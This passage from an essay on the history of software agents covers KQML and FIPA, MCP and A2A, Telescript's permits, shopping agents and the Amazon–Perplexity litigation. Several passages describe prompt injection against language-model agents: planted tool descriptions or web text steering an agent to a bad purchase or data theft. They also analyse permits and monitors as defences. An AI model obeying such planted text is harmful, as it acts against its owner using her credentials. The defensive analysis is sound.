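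Commitments work better for offers and promises than for plain statements. An agent that reports rain can be committed to the truth of its report, but someone still has to check whether it is raining. The approach also needs a record that both sides accept and some penalty for defaulting, and imposing a penalty requires knowing who is behind the agent.

### Agreeing on the words

A message with a clear speech act is still useless if two agents mean different things by "box". KQML and FIPA's language both had a field for naming a vocabulary, but somebody had to write the vocabulary and persuade others to adopt it. Researchers at Stanford ran a web server where groups could assemble vocabularies from existing parts and check them for contradictions. The server helped people who were already cooperating. According to Petrova and colleagues, agents in the Agentcities experiment followed FIPA's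 standards but still needed extra agreements before they could work together.

In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, proposed the Semantic Web with James Hendler and Ora Lassila. They wanted websites to publish facts in a form that programs could reason about. In the Resource Description Framework (RDF), each fact has three parts. A clinic might state that Dr Lee (the subject) accepts (the relation) a certain insurance plan (the object). A second standard, the Web Ontology Language (OWL), is used to define the terms and connect them. A site can use it to state that its "physician" means the same as another site's "doctor", so that an agent can combine facts from both. The standard example was two personal agents arranging a medical appointment this way.

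*Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) points out that agents were central to the plan for the Semantic Web, although later surveys mostly treat it as a technology for data. Its advantage over KQML was that two agents no longer had to agree on a vocabulary between themselves, because both could read the definitions on the web. But site owners had to label their pages, mostly for no reward, and by 2006 Berners-Lee and colleagues conceded that the idea "remains largely unrealised". A modest descendant, Schema.org, did spread. It is a shared vocabulary for everyday things such as products and events, and in 2016 more than 31% of web pages carried its labels.

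### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's 2024 standard for linking models to outside tools and data. The operator of a calendar or database writes a small program called a server. When an application connects, the server lists its tools, with each tool's input format and a description in ordinary language for the model to read. Each application and service needs to support the protocol only once, so connecting ten applications to twenty services takes 30 implementations instead of up to 200 separate connectors.

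Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), from 2025, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a file called an Agent Card at a standard place on its website. The card lists what the agent can do, its address and how to log in. Another agent can send it a task and follow the task's status, from submitted to completed, failed or cancelled. A travel-booking agent could use A2A to pass a booking to a hotel's agent, which could use MCP to search the hotel's reservations.

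Both protocols are now run outside the companies that invented them. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025, and a competing protocol from IBM merged into A2A that August. Petrova and colleagues report that the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, launched in December 2025, now hosts both MCP and A2A.

The official MCP registry listed more than 3,000 public tool servers in early 2026, and over 50 organisations had deployed Agent Cards. Neither figure measures how much they are used, and Petrova and colleagues caution that their material on recent adoption comes largely from official announcements. Still, MCP and A2A have started much faster than FIPA did. In spring 1998, Labrou and colleagues knew of no published, deployed system that used FIPA's language, and wrote that no major company had taken an interest in agent languages.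 FIPA's standards were later used mainly inside closed company systems. The companies behind MCP and A2A also make the models and run the cloud services, so they can build support for the protocols into their own products.

Neither protocol requires a formal vocabulary. If a tool's description reads "Cancels a booking", the model has to infer whether the customer gets a refund. MCP does not guarantee that the model will interpret the description as the programmer intended, or that the tool does what its description claims. A malicious description can also contain a prompt injection.

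### Is this reinventing the wheel?

Botti's charge that developers of "agentic AI" are reinventing an established field has support from Bădică and colleagues, who worry that the rush of new designs will bury what the older field learned. For communication, much of the charge holds up:

| Job | 1990s | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing what an agent can do | KQML's "advertise" | A2A's Agent Card |
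| Looking up a service | Facilitator, FIPA's directory | MCP registry |
| Following a request to its end | FIPA's "agree" and "failure" | A2A's task status |
| Getting updates | KQML's "subscribe" | A2A's notifications |
| Fixing what terms mean | A named vocabulary | Plain-language descriptions |

This history is easy to miss. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen examined 16 diagrams of the history of AI and found that none mentioned software agents or the Semantic Web as a boom. But Petrova and colleagues see the new protocols as a response to the old ones' failures, chiefly their complexity and their poor fit with the web. If so, the designers deliberately redid the earlier work in a simpler form.

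The last row of the table shows a real change. FIPA had a message called "not-understood", and an agent that met an unfamiliar term could do little except send it. A language model can usually work out from context that "physician" means "doctor", even if nobody has written the connection down. Botti grants this, and he calls the models' ability to take an arbitrary instruction and break it into steps a leap beyond agents with a fixed library of plans.

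This is also the best reply to the charge. The older researchers spent years on formal vocabularies because their programs could not read ordinary language, and now programs can. Some of today's agents work without a protocol, operating ordinary websites by looking at the screen and clicking, so they can use a shop that doesn't support MCP. On this view, agents no longer need the formal vocabularies.

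The reply works well for finding a service and understanding roughly what it offers, but less well when a small misreading has serious consequences. Bădică and colleagues note that natural language brings back the ambiguity that formal languages were meant to remove. If one agent offers delivery "by Friday", meaning before Friday, and the other takes this to include Friday, they disagree even though both readings are reasonable. The new protocols have kept some structure for this reason. MCP tools specify the format of their inputs, and Microsoft's NLWeb project combines MCP with Schema.org's labels.

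### Identity, trust and checking what an agent says

Being better at reading messages does little to help an agent deal with agents it doesn't know. Labrou and colleagues complained in 1999 that the debate over meaning had crowded out work on naming, registration and authentication. MCP likewise launched without a standard way to log in and gained one later.

Agent identity is a harder problem now in one respect. A FIPA agent's name was tied to the platform it ran on, whereas a present-day agent may exist only for a single task, too briefly to build a reputation. An operator whose agent has cheated customers can easily start another under a new name. Permanent identities would prevent this, but would make it slower to create agents in large numbers. A2A's version 1.0, from January 2026, added signed Agent Cards, which let a buyer's agent verify who issued a card but not whether the agent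 it describes is trustworthy.

If a user's agent delegates work to a second agent, which delegates to a third, A2A also has no standard way to pass along what the user agreed to. The user could issue a narrower permission for each step, but would have to foresee the steps when the task began.

FIPA's approach to checking what an agent says would be no easier to apply to a language model than to the stock server with the old file. When a hotel's agent reports that it has booked a room, nobody can settle whether it believes this. Under the public-commitment approach, the buyer could instead check whether the hotel has the reservation and charged the agreed price. Petrova and colleagues expect development to go this way, with signed tool descriptions and conditions that software checks while a tool runs. Those checks will need exact terms for what they compare, such as the amount, the currency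 and the date, so some small formal vocabularies will probably have to come back.

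## Telescript: programs that travelled with a permit

In Telescript, a mid-1990s system from General Magic of Sunnyvale, California, an agent was a running program that could stop partway through its work, move across the network to another computer and carry on from its next instruction. Agents that used KQML or FIPA's language stayed on their own computers and exchanged messages. Telescript required computer owners to let strangers' programs run on their machines, so every agent had a permit that limited what it could do, how long it could exist and how much it could spend. Telescript lasted only a few years, but developers now put similar limits on language-model agents.

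### Sending the program instead of the messages

In *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996), Jim White, who led the work on Telescript for part of its development, gives the example of a user who wants to delete all files at least two months old from a server. Normally, her computer would ask for a list of the files and their ages, then send a separate request to delete each old one. The server would answer every request, so deleting n files would take 2(n + 1) messages, or 102 messages for 50 files. A Telescript agent would travel to the server in one message, however many files there were, and do the sorting and deleting there.

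This suited pocket devices on slow, expensive wireless links, because the owner could send an agent off, disconnect and collect it later. White also saw a commercial advantage. Outside developers could write any program for a personal computer, but they needed the company's permission to install one on the servers of a service such as America Online. If the servers accepted agents, a user could buy a program and send it in.

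A Telescript network consisted of places, such as a shop or a user's pocket communicator. Each computer ran an engine, a program that executed the agents' instructions. To travel, an agent used the "go" instruction with a ticket, which specified the destination and could set a time limit for the trip. Once there, it used "meet" with a petition, which specified the agent to meet, usually the resident agent that represented the shop. If the meeting went ahead, the two agents could call each other's procedures directly. If the place refused entry or the other agent refused the meeting, the instruction failed and the visiting agent had to handle the failure.

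Every agent and place also had an authority, meaning the person or organisation it represented, and could neither hide nor falsify it. When an agent tried to move to computers run by a different operator, that operator checked its authority and could turn it away.

### What the permit limited

General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) lists what a permit could control. Some entries were yes or no, such as whether the agent could travel, create other agents or charge them for services. Others were amounts: the agent's maximum age in seconds, its maximum size, and its allowance in teleclicks, Telescript's unit of payment.

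The agent's owner, the operator of the region and the place the agent was visiting each set a permit, and the engine applied the strictest value of each entry. If the owner allows 1,000 teleclicks, the region 500 and the place an unlimited number, the agent can spend 500. If the owner and the region let the agent create other agents but the place does not, it can't create any until it leaves that place.

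The engine blocked any action an agent's permit forbade, and it destroyed any agent that used up one of its allowed amounts. An agent could not get round its spending limit by copying itself, because any allowance it gave to a new agent came out of its own. *Info on Telescript*, a mailing-list account from 1994, calls a secure permit crucial for preventing agents from cloning themselves until the computer crashes.

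### One errand from start to finish

White's paper includes the program for a shopping agent that waits for a price to fall. Suppose a user wants a camera for no more than $380, and a warehouse sells it for $420 but cuts all its prices by 5% on the first of every month.

1. On 10 January the user's communicator creates the agent. Its permit allows it 100 days and 1,000 teleclicks.
2. The agent records its home address. It then puts a temporary permit on itself for 90% of each amount, so that it will have 10 days and 100 teleclicks left for getting home.
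3. It travels to the warehouse, and the user can switch off her communicator.
4. It looks up the camera in the catalogue and finds the price too high. The warehouse has given it a read-only view, so it can't change the price itself. It asks for a signal whenever prices fall, and waits.
5. The price drops to $399 on 1 February and $379.05 on 1 March. The agent records the second price.
6. It travels home, meets the program that sent it, reports the price and ends. It refuses every other request for a meeting, which keeps the report private from other agents.

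If the user had asked for a price of $340, the camera would still have cost about $360 when the 90 days ran out on 10 April. The engine would have interrupted the shopping, and the agent would have returned home to report the failure. Without the reserve, the engine would have destroyed the agent in the warehouse.

This agent only reports a price, but White also imagined agents that bought things. One chose a romantic comedy every Friday, ordered a pizza and charged both to its owner's Visa card. The sellers' agents checked that the name on the card matched the visitor's authority. The permit limited how many teleclicks an agent could spend but not what it charged to the card, so an agent with a faulty program could have ordered too many pizzas without exceeding its permit.

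### What happened to PersonaLink

AT&T opened PersonaLink, the first communications service to use Telescript, in September 1994. The company described the agents as "intelligent assistants" that went to places in an electronic community and carried out their owners' instructions. Customers reached the service from two pocket devices, Sony's Magic Link and Motorola's Envoy, and used it mainly for messaging.

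PersonaLink attracted little business. In April 1996, *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (Los Angeles Times, 1996) reported that it was still the only commercial online service using Telescript and that AT&T was considering closing it. In July, AT&T (1996) announced that PersonaLink would end on 30 August, less than two years after it opened, as part of a move from proprietary network services to the internet. Subscribers were to get an ordinary internet email program and web browser instead, which General Magic (1996) supplied.

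The closure is weak evidence against mobile agents themselves, since AT&T was giving up its own kind of network altogether. Telescript's ownership probably hurt it too. General Magic claimed copyright in the language and believed that nobody else could write an engine for it without infringing. Danny Lange had created a rival system, Aglets, with Mitsuru Oshima at IBM before joining General Magic, which by then had rebuilt Telescript's ideas in the widely used language Java. In *Mobile Objects and Mobile Agents* (1998), he linked Telescript's "short life" to its proprietary language and network design.

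### Protecting the host, and protecting the agent

Anyone who accepted mobile agents needed protection from them. Telescript's engine provided it by checking each agent's authority and enforcing its permit. An agent could do only what the language allowed, much as a web page's code today can do only what the browser allows. David Kotz, who co-directed a mobile-agent project at Dartmouth College, thought in 1999 that researchers had solved most of these problems in theory, but he was not sure that any existing system was robust enough for many people to install it.

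The agent also needed protection from its host, which was much harder to provide. *Info on Telescript* reports that a place apparently could not hold a visiting agent to ransom unless the place's owner bypassed the security features and altered the engine. But the engine ran on the owner's computer, so a dishonest owner was in a good position to alter it.

In another of White's examples, an agent visits about 25 camera shops in turn, carrying a list of the three lowest prices it has found. A shop that can read the list knows what price it has to beat, and might charge $399 for a camera it would otherwise have sold for $350. If the shop can also change the list, it can remove its competitors from it.

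Giovanni Vigna, a security researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls such tampering "brainwashing" in *Mobile Agents* (2004) and considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to detect and prevent. The altered agent continues its journey under its owner's name, so the owner gets the blame for what it does. Vigna adds that a mobile agent can't hide data from the computer it runs on. If it needs a private key to sign a contract there, that computer can read the key. Cryptographers had suggested that hosts run encrypted programs, but Vigna knew of no practical use of the method.

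A permit doesn't help here, because the host's own engine does the counting. Telescript did let agents check a place's authority and visit only places their owners trusted. But the camera buyer's agent would then have had to skip any shop he had never heard of, perhaps including the cheapest.

### Were mobile agents a good idea?

In 1994, the IBM researchers David Chess, Colin Harrison and Aaron Kershenbaum published a report titled "Mobile Agents: Are They a Good Idea?" White cited it as making the case for moving programs while they run. Charles Petrie of Stanford, a critic, said that it had found promise only in real-time control and remote instruments. Both readings have some basis, because the IBM researchers accepted that other methods could do nearly every individual job, but argued for having one general framework for all of them.

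Lange gave seven reasons for using mobile agents. The agents reduced network traffic, reacted faster because they acted locally, and kept working while their owner's device was offline. They could also bring their own communication protocols, spread themselves across machines, run on different kinds of computer, and leave a machine that was about to shut down.

In 1999, Milojicic interviewed five researchers and developers for *Mobile agent applications*, and even the supporters of mobile agents made modest claims. Lange conceded that conventional designs could do almost everything mobile agents did. Dag Johansen of the University of Tromsø had one of the best results. His group sent agents of 5 to 6 kilobytes to filter a multi-terabyte store of satellite images, which used far less bandwidth than a conventional version of the same program. However, the group had first designed agents to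 make several stops, and found that most real applications needed only one.

That finding undercuts much of Telescript's design, since a program can be sent to one server and return an answer without having to travel while running. Petrie quoted a later remark by Chess, who was struggling to find any reason to want agents that made several stops "except that it'd be a way cool thing to play with". Petrie also thought General Magic had never shown that sending agents was more efficient than sending messages, and had wrongly assumed that bandwidth would stay scarce.

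Kotz asked why anyone would want to host the agents. People ran web servers because they wanted others to see their pages, but had no similar reason to lend strangers their processors. When Dartmouth invited organisations around the world to host each other's agents, only five machines joined. (Retailers would later resist shopping agents that did no more than read their pages.)

By 2004 Vigna had listed ten reasons why mobile agents failed. Besides the two attacks by hosts, he argued that the agents generally performed worse than simpler methods and were hard to design, write, test and authenticate. They also needed special software on every host and a shared vocabulary, and they closely resembled worms, programs that spread themselves from computer to computer. Roth (2004), in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents*, wrote that malware was the only kind of mobile agent in widespread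 use.

Simpler forms of mobile code did succeed. A browser downloads JavaScript and runs it on the user's computer, and a client can send a query to a database server, which runs it there. Neither kind of code travels from host to host collecting results that a later host could alter.

### The permit returns

Most language-model agents stay where they are and send requests one at a time, which is the method White wanted to replace. Even so, most of the entries in a Telescript permit have a modern equivalent:

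| Telescript permit | Limit on a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| May it travel? | A list of network addresses it may contact |
| May it create other agents? | A limit on starting further agents |
| Maximum age | An expiry time on its access token |
| Maximum size | Limits on memory and disk space |
| Allowance in teleclicks | A cap on computing costs or payments |

A sandbox enforces several of these limits. It is a closed-off environment in which the operating system decides which files and network addresses a program can reach. Narrow credentials similarly limit what an agent can do on other companies' computers. For example, a token might allow an agent to read a calendar for one hour but not to change it. In both cases the check is outside the model, whereas the Softbot's dont-disturb rules were inside the planner.

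Payment mandates provide a safeguard that White's agents lacked when using the Visa card. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a mandate is a statement that the user signs cryptographically. One type sets conditions in advance, such as what the agent may buy and the highest price it may pay. Another records the exact basket and total the user approved. A bank or payment company can check the purchase against the mandate. This improves on Telescript, where the user had to trust the host's engine to count correctly.

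### The hostile host returns as text

Today's agent no longer runs on the shop's computer, so the shop can't rewrite its memory. But a language model takes in the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between instructions and information. If a page contains a prompt injection, the agent may follow it and use its owner's name and credentials to work for somebody else, an effect similar to Vigna's brainwashing.

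A malicious web page has less power over a language-model agent than a hostile host had over a Telescript agent, because the model may well ignore the page's instructions. But many more people can attempt an attack. A Telescript agent was exposed only to the operators of the computers it visited, while a language-model agent reads emails from strangers and customer reviews on reputable sites, so checking who runs a site is not enough.

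A permit can't prevent this, because it controls what an agent may do, not why it does it. Suppose a user authorises the purchase of running shoes for up to $120, and a planted text steers the agent to a poor pair at $119. The purchase meets every condition of the mandate. The user has lost up to $119, but her account is otherwise safe.

If p is the probability that an attack takes over the agent during a task, and L is the most that the permit lets it lose, then:

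expected loss per task ≤ p × L

Permits reduce L. Training the model to ignore planted instructions reduces p, as does adding a second model to review its actions.

The best published values of p are now very low. None of the 720 attacks in Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code's auto mode succeeded. If the attacks were independent, that result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 tasks that each faced a similar attack could lead to up to about 40 takeovers. If each task had a $50 spending limit, those takeovers would cost at most about $2,000, but a single takeover of an agent with access to a company's whole account could be ruinous. Real attackers can also keep changing their methods until something works, so their success rate could be higher than in a fixed test.

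Limits also help when nobody is attacking. If an agent misreads an ambiguous request and buys the wrong thing, a spending cap reduces the loss, just as it would in an attack.

Private information is harder to protect with a permit than money is, because the harm from a leaked medical record can't be capped the way spending can be capped at $50. An agent may also need permission to read its user's mail and to send messages. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they allow the agent to send private mail to a stranger. Telescript's permits set a separate limit for each capability and could not express a rule about combinations. A developer today can split the job, so that the agent reading messages from strangers cannot access private files or send anything. The user then loses some of the convenience of one assistant that can read a message, look up the answer and reply.

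## Shopping agents and the shops that blocked them

In White's Telescript example, the warehouse's owner had agreed in advance to receive agents by installing an engine. Web shops had made no such agreement, but anyone with a browser could see their prices, and from 1995 programmers sent agents to collect those prices without asking. Several shops blocked the agents. Thirty years later, Amazon is blocking agents built on language models, and American courts are still deciding whether it can.

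### BargainFinder and the CD shops

Andersen Consulting, a large consultancy, put BargainFinder on the web in 1995. The user typed the name of an album, and the program looked it up at several online CD shops and listed the prices. Its programmers had to write a wrapper for each shop by hand. A wrapper is code that lets an agent read one website, in this case by filling in the shop's search form and finding the price on the page that came back.

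*A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, 1997) describes informal tests in which BargainFinder tried eight shops. Three blocked it and three gave it prices. It found nothing at the other two, although the researchers themselves could find the albums there, so its wrappers may have been out of date. A 1998 survey of shopping agents by Robert Guttman, Alexandros Moukas and Pattie Maes also reported that about a third of shops blocked it.

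According to the survey, shops did not want to compete on price alone. They had added other services to their websites, which BargainFinder's users never saw. Suppose one shop pays for album reviews and sound clips and charges $14 for a CD, while another offers neither and charges $12.50. A customer can read the reviews at the first shop, then let the agent send her to the second. If enough people do this, the first shop will stop paying for reviews. The shops' complaint is reasonable, but blocking the agent also protects a shop that charges $14 and offers nothing extra.

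According to the same survey, about as many little-known shops asked Andersen to include them as had blocked the program. The little-known shops had few regular customers to lose, and a low price was their best chance of attracting new ones.

### How ShopBot learned to read a shop

Etzioni and Weld, who had built the Softbot, worked with Robert Doorenbos on ShopBot, an agent that could write its own wrappers. ShopBot needed the address of a shop's home page and a description of the type of product. An expert wrote each description once, for all software or all CDs. ShopBot couldn't understand English, so it relied on features that shops provide to help their human customers, such as a search form, the same layout for every product and a new line for each one.

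To learn a new shop, it went through these steps:

1. It follows links from the home page and collects the forms it finds, discarding any that ask for a name, address or phone number.
2. It decides what to type in each box by comparing the words in front of the box with a list of synonyms for "title", "manufacturer" and so on.
3. It searches for a product that doesn't exist, such as "qrsabcdummynosuchprod", to learn what the shop's "not found" page looks like.
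4. It searches for several popular products and removes the top and bottom of the result pages, which are the same each time.
5. It splits the rest into lines and reduces each line to its formatting.
6. It scores each format and assumes that the one with the highest score is the shop's layout for products.

In step 5, ShopBot keeps the HTML tags, the codes that tell a browser how to display a page, and replaces all the words between them with "text". One of the paper's examples is a line inviting the customer to click a link for the price of Encarta, an encyclopedia on CD-ROM. It becomes:

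`<li>text<a>text</a>text`

In step 6, a format's score is the number of its lines that contain text, plus the number that contain a price, plus the number that contain a required detail such as the product's name. Suppose 12 lines share a format, and 10 of them contain a price and 11 contain the name. The format scores 12 + 10 + 11 = 33. Three lines of advertising in another format, with no prices or product names, score 3. Shops usually stock several versions of a popular product, so the format of the product lines tends to score much higher than the others.

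ShopBot repeated this for each form and kept the form with the best result. Learning a shop took 5 to 15 minutes, and ShopBot had to relearn it only if the shop changed its search form or layout. When a user asked for a product, ShopBot queried all the shops at once and sorted the offers by price.

### What the tests found

Doorenbos and colleagues asked seven people who were new to online shopping to find the best prices for four software products. Three used ShopBot, two used the Netscape browser's search tools and a list of twelve shops that ShopBot covered, and two used only the search tools. The table shows each group's average time and the prices it found.

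| | ShopBot | Search tools and list of shops | Search tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes:seconds) | 13:20 | 112:30 | 58:30 |
| Netscape Navigator | $30.71 | $38.21 | $40.95 |
| Hummingbird eXceed | $373.06 | not found | $610.00 |
| Microsoft Word | $282.71 | $282.71 | $294.97 |
| Intuit Quicken | $42.95 | $41.50 | $42.95 |

Together, the four products cost $729.43 with ShopBot and $988.87 with search tools alone, but $236.94 of the $259.44 difference came from eXceed. The prices are weak evidence because each group had only two or three people. The difference in time is more convincing. People who had the list took longest, and Doorenbos and colleagues suspected that the tedium of checking shops one by one also led them to make mistakes.

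To test how well ShopBot's learning worked on other shops, the researchers had someone unfamiliar with it find software shops with a search form. ShopBot could use all ten shops the person found, though the researchers had studied four of them while designing it and had to help it reach the search form at another. After the researchers spent a day describing CDs for ShopBot, it worked at four CD shops, compared with three for BargainFinder.

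It still could not tell an upgrade from the full product, so upgrades, which are cheaper, appeared at the top of the list. The researchers also planned to give it rough price expectations, so that it would treat Encarta for $1.00 as a likely error rather than a bargain. A language-model agent can usually handle both problems without special programming, because it can read the product's description.

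### Jango and the customer's own browser

Etzioni and Weld helped found Netbot, which turned the research into a product called Jango. The web portal Excite bought Netbot in late 1997, reportedly for about $35 million in shares, and used Jango in its shopping service. Excite's successor, Excite@Home, went bankrupt in 2001.

BargainFinder's requests all came from Andersen's computers, so a shop could refuse them by blocking a few addresses. Jango's first version got around such blocks by sending requests from each user's own browser, which made them look like visits from ordinary customers. Guttman and colleagues pointed out that this left shops with few options, because any catalogue that customers could read was now open to agents too.

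Maes thought agents would continue to shift power from sellers to buyers, according to the strategy+business profile *Pattie Maes and Her Agents Provocateurs* (about 2000). Her company Frictionless Commerce compared products on price, delivery times, warranties and other features. This addresses part of the CD shops' complaint, because a shop with better service can win the comparison.

The rest of the conflict is harder to resolve. Many shops earn money from advertising and from extra items that customers notice while looking for something else. They also depend on customers who return out of habit without checking prices elsewhere. An agent that serves its user well ignores the advertisements, buys only what the user asked for and compares prices every time. Even if it brings a shop more orders, the shop may earn less from each one.

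The agent's developer may have its own interests too. It can take commissions from shops or sell them a better position in the results, in which case the user is again dealing with a salesman.

### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

Bidder's Edge ran a website where people could search many online auctions at once. To make these searches fast, it regularly copied listings from eBay and other auction sites into its own database. eBay was willing to let Bidder's Edge look up items only when a Bidder's Edge user ran a search. The two companies failed to agree on a licence, and in late 1999 eBay blocked 169 IP addresses it believed Bidder's Edge was using. Bidder's Edge continued through proxy servers, which passed on its requests and hid where they came from.

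In May 2000 a federal judge in California, Ronald Whyte, ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated programs to copy eBay's auction listings. He relied on trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with someone's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. The public could visit the site only on eBay's conditions, and eBay had told Bidder's Edge that its programs were not allowed.

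The weak point in eBay's case was proving harm. Bidder's Edge sent about 100,000 requests a day, which by eBay's figures was at most 1.53% of the requests it received. The judge reasoned that this still deprived eBay of part of its own capacity, and that other companies would follow if he allowed it. Twenty companies sending as many requests would account for about 31% of the load. eBay and Bidder's Edge settled in 2001, after Bidder's Edge had closed.

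The judge's reasoning would let a site owner exclude almost any program it disliked, since every visit uses some capacity. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court narrowed the rule to intruders that damage a computer system, impair its working, or threaten to do either. A shopping agent that visits a few pages for one customer does none of these, because it uses about as much capacity as the customer would have used herself, and possibly less.

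### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Her browser then makes the request to Amazon. As with Jango, Amazon communicates only with the user's own computer.

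*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's account of the dispute. In November 2024 Perplexity was placing orders for its users through a few Amazon accounts of its own, which made returns difficult, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store, presenting itself as the ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent openly, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. Within 24 hours Perplexity had released a new version that got past the block.

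In the letter, Amazon gave security and the shopping experience as its reasons for keeping Comet out. Researchers had shown that attackers could use prompt injection to make Comet steal data, and Amazon said it could not manage that risk if the agent was disguised. Amazon also said it had invested billions of dollars in the shopping experience, and complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and did not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. The CD shops had made much the same complaint about BargainFinder's effect on shopping.

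Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Battle of the robots*, Perplexity had already called Amazon's demands bullying and argued that users had the right to choose their own assistant. It later told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does have commercial interests here beyond its customers' safety, since it sells advertising throughout its store and has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites. In January 2026 CNBC reported complaints from small retailers whose products Amazon had listed through Buy for Me without their agreement.

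On 9 March 2026 a federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply until the case is decided. The judge thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised the Assistant, whether or not the account holders had. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended it a week later while considering Perplexity's appeal.

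### Who accesses the shop?

The main law in the case, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, was written to combat hacking. It applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information. To sue under it, Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The district court had focused on whether Amazon had given permission, but on 4 August the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

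The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity itself probably had not entered Amazon's system. The word "whoever" in the law means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity could still have been the person responsible, because a company counts as a person under this law and Perplexity's servers determine each step the Assistant takes. Amazon made this argument, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, while Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in the user's address. The judges found for Perplexity because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They concluded that the user had entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help.

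They had to explain why *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) came out differently. In that earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had given the company permission. The company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court assumed that this was access.

The judges also worried about users. Breaking this law can be a crime, so if using an agent on a site that forbids it was hacking, millions of ordinary shoppers might be criminals. Courts are supposed to read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the judges considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, since it amounted to a claim that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. Amazon's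 security concerns did not convince them either. According to the opinion, an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The result protects users, but it depends heavily on how the messages travel. Some agents run the browser on the developer's own computers, as OpenAI's Operator did in 2025. Such an agent can make the same purchase for the same person, and the shop may notice little difference, but the developer's computers contact the shop's servers directly. The court did not decide whether that would count as access, or whether using an agent with more autonomy would.

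### Terms of use, and the block on Muse

The court also limited its ruling to the hacking laws: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Amazon could still sue for breach of contract or under other rules, and the court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon could regulate its users through its terms of service. These options may matter more than the main ruling. In an earlier case, hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, persuaded the Ninth Circuit that doing so was probably not hacking. It then lost on LinkedIn's terms of use, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

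Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling rested on a preliminary record of how Comet works, so new facts could change the result.

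By then Amazon was also in a dispute with Meta. On the evening of 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at the launch that the passwords went into secure storage, where Muse could use them without seeing them. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

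Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that lists a restaurant's menu and takes a fee, but an agent that uses one customer's account to buy what she asked for is more like a friend she sends to the shop. The shop can still turn the friend away, and it has more reason to if he refuses to say who he is.

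Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves would help shops deal with fraud and hijacked agents, but it would also make agents easy to block. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant, and under present rules it had little reason to agree. A law could require agents to identify themselves and forbid large shops to exclude them without a good reason, such as a security risk, though someone would have to decide which reasons were good enough.

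Relying on terms of use moves the risk to customers, because if the user is the one who enters the shop, she may also be the one who breaks its rules. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments at the end of McCarthy's article, sees no easy solution. Sites need some power to keep out hostile programs, but they tend to claim more than they need, and people can't check the conditions of every site they visit. A shop is more likely to close an account than to sue a customer, but the risk of losing an account with years of purchases in it would put many people off using an agent.

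### Kasbah: agents on both sides

At MIT, Anthony Chavez and Maes avoided the problem of unwilling shops by building a market in which every buyer and seller used an agent. In Kasbah, which they presented in 1996, a seller told her agent what she was selling, the price she wanted, the lowest price she would accept, her deadline and how fast to lower the price. The agent then looked for buyers' agents and negotiated with them. She could require it to check with her before closing a deal.

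Maes gave an example in her 1997 debate with Shneiderman: an agent offers a CD at $12 and may go no lower than $9 over two months. If x is the fraction of the time that has passed, a simple way to write the asking price is:

price = 12 − 3xᵏ

Here k is 1 for a linear curve, 2 for a quadratic curve and 3 for a cubic one.

| Time passed | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $11.25 | $11.81 | $11.95 |
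| Half | $10.50 | $11.25 | $11.63 |
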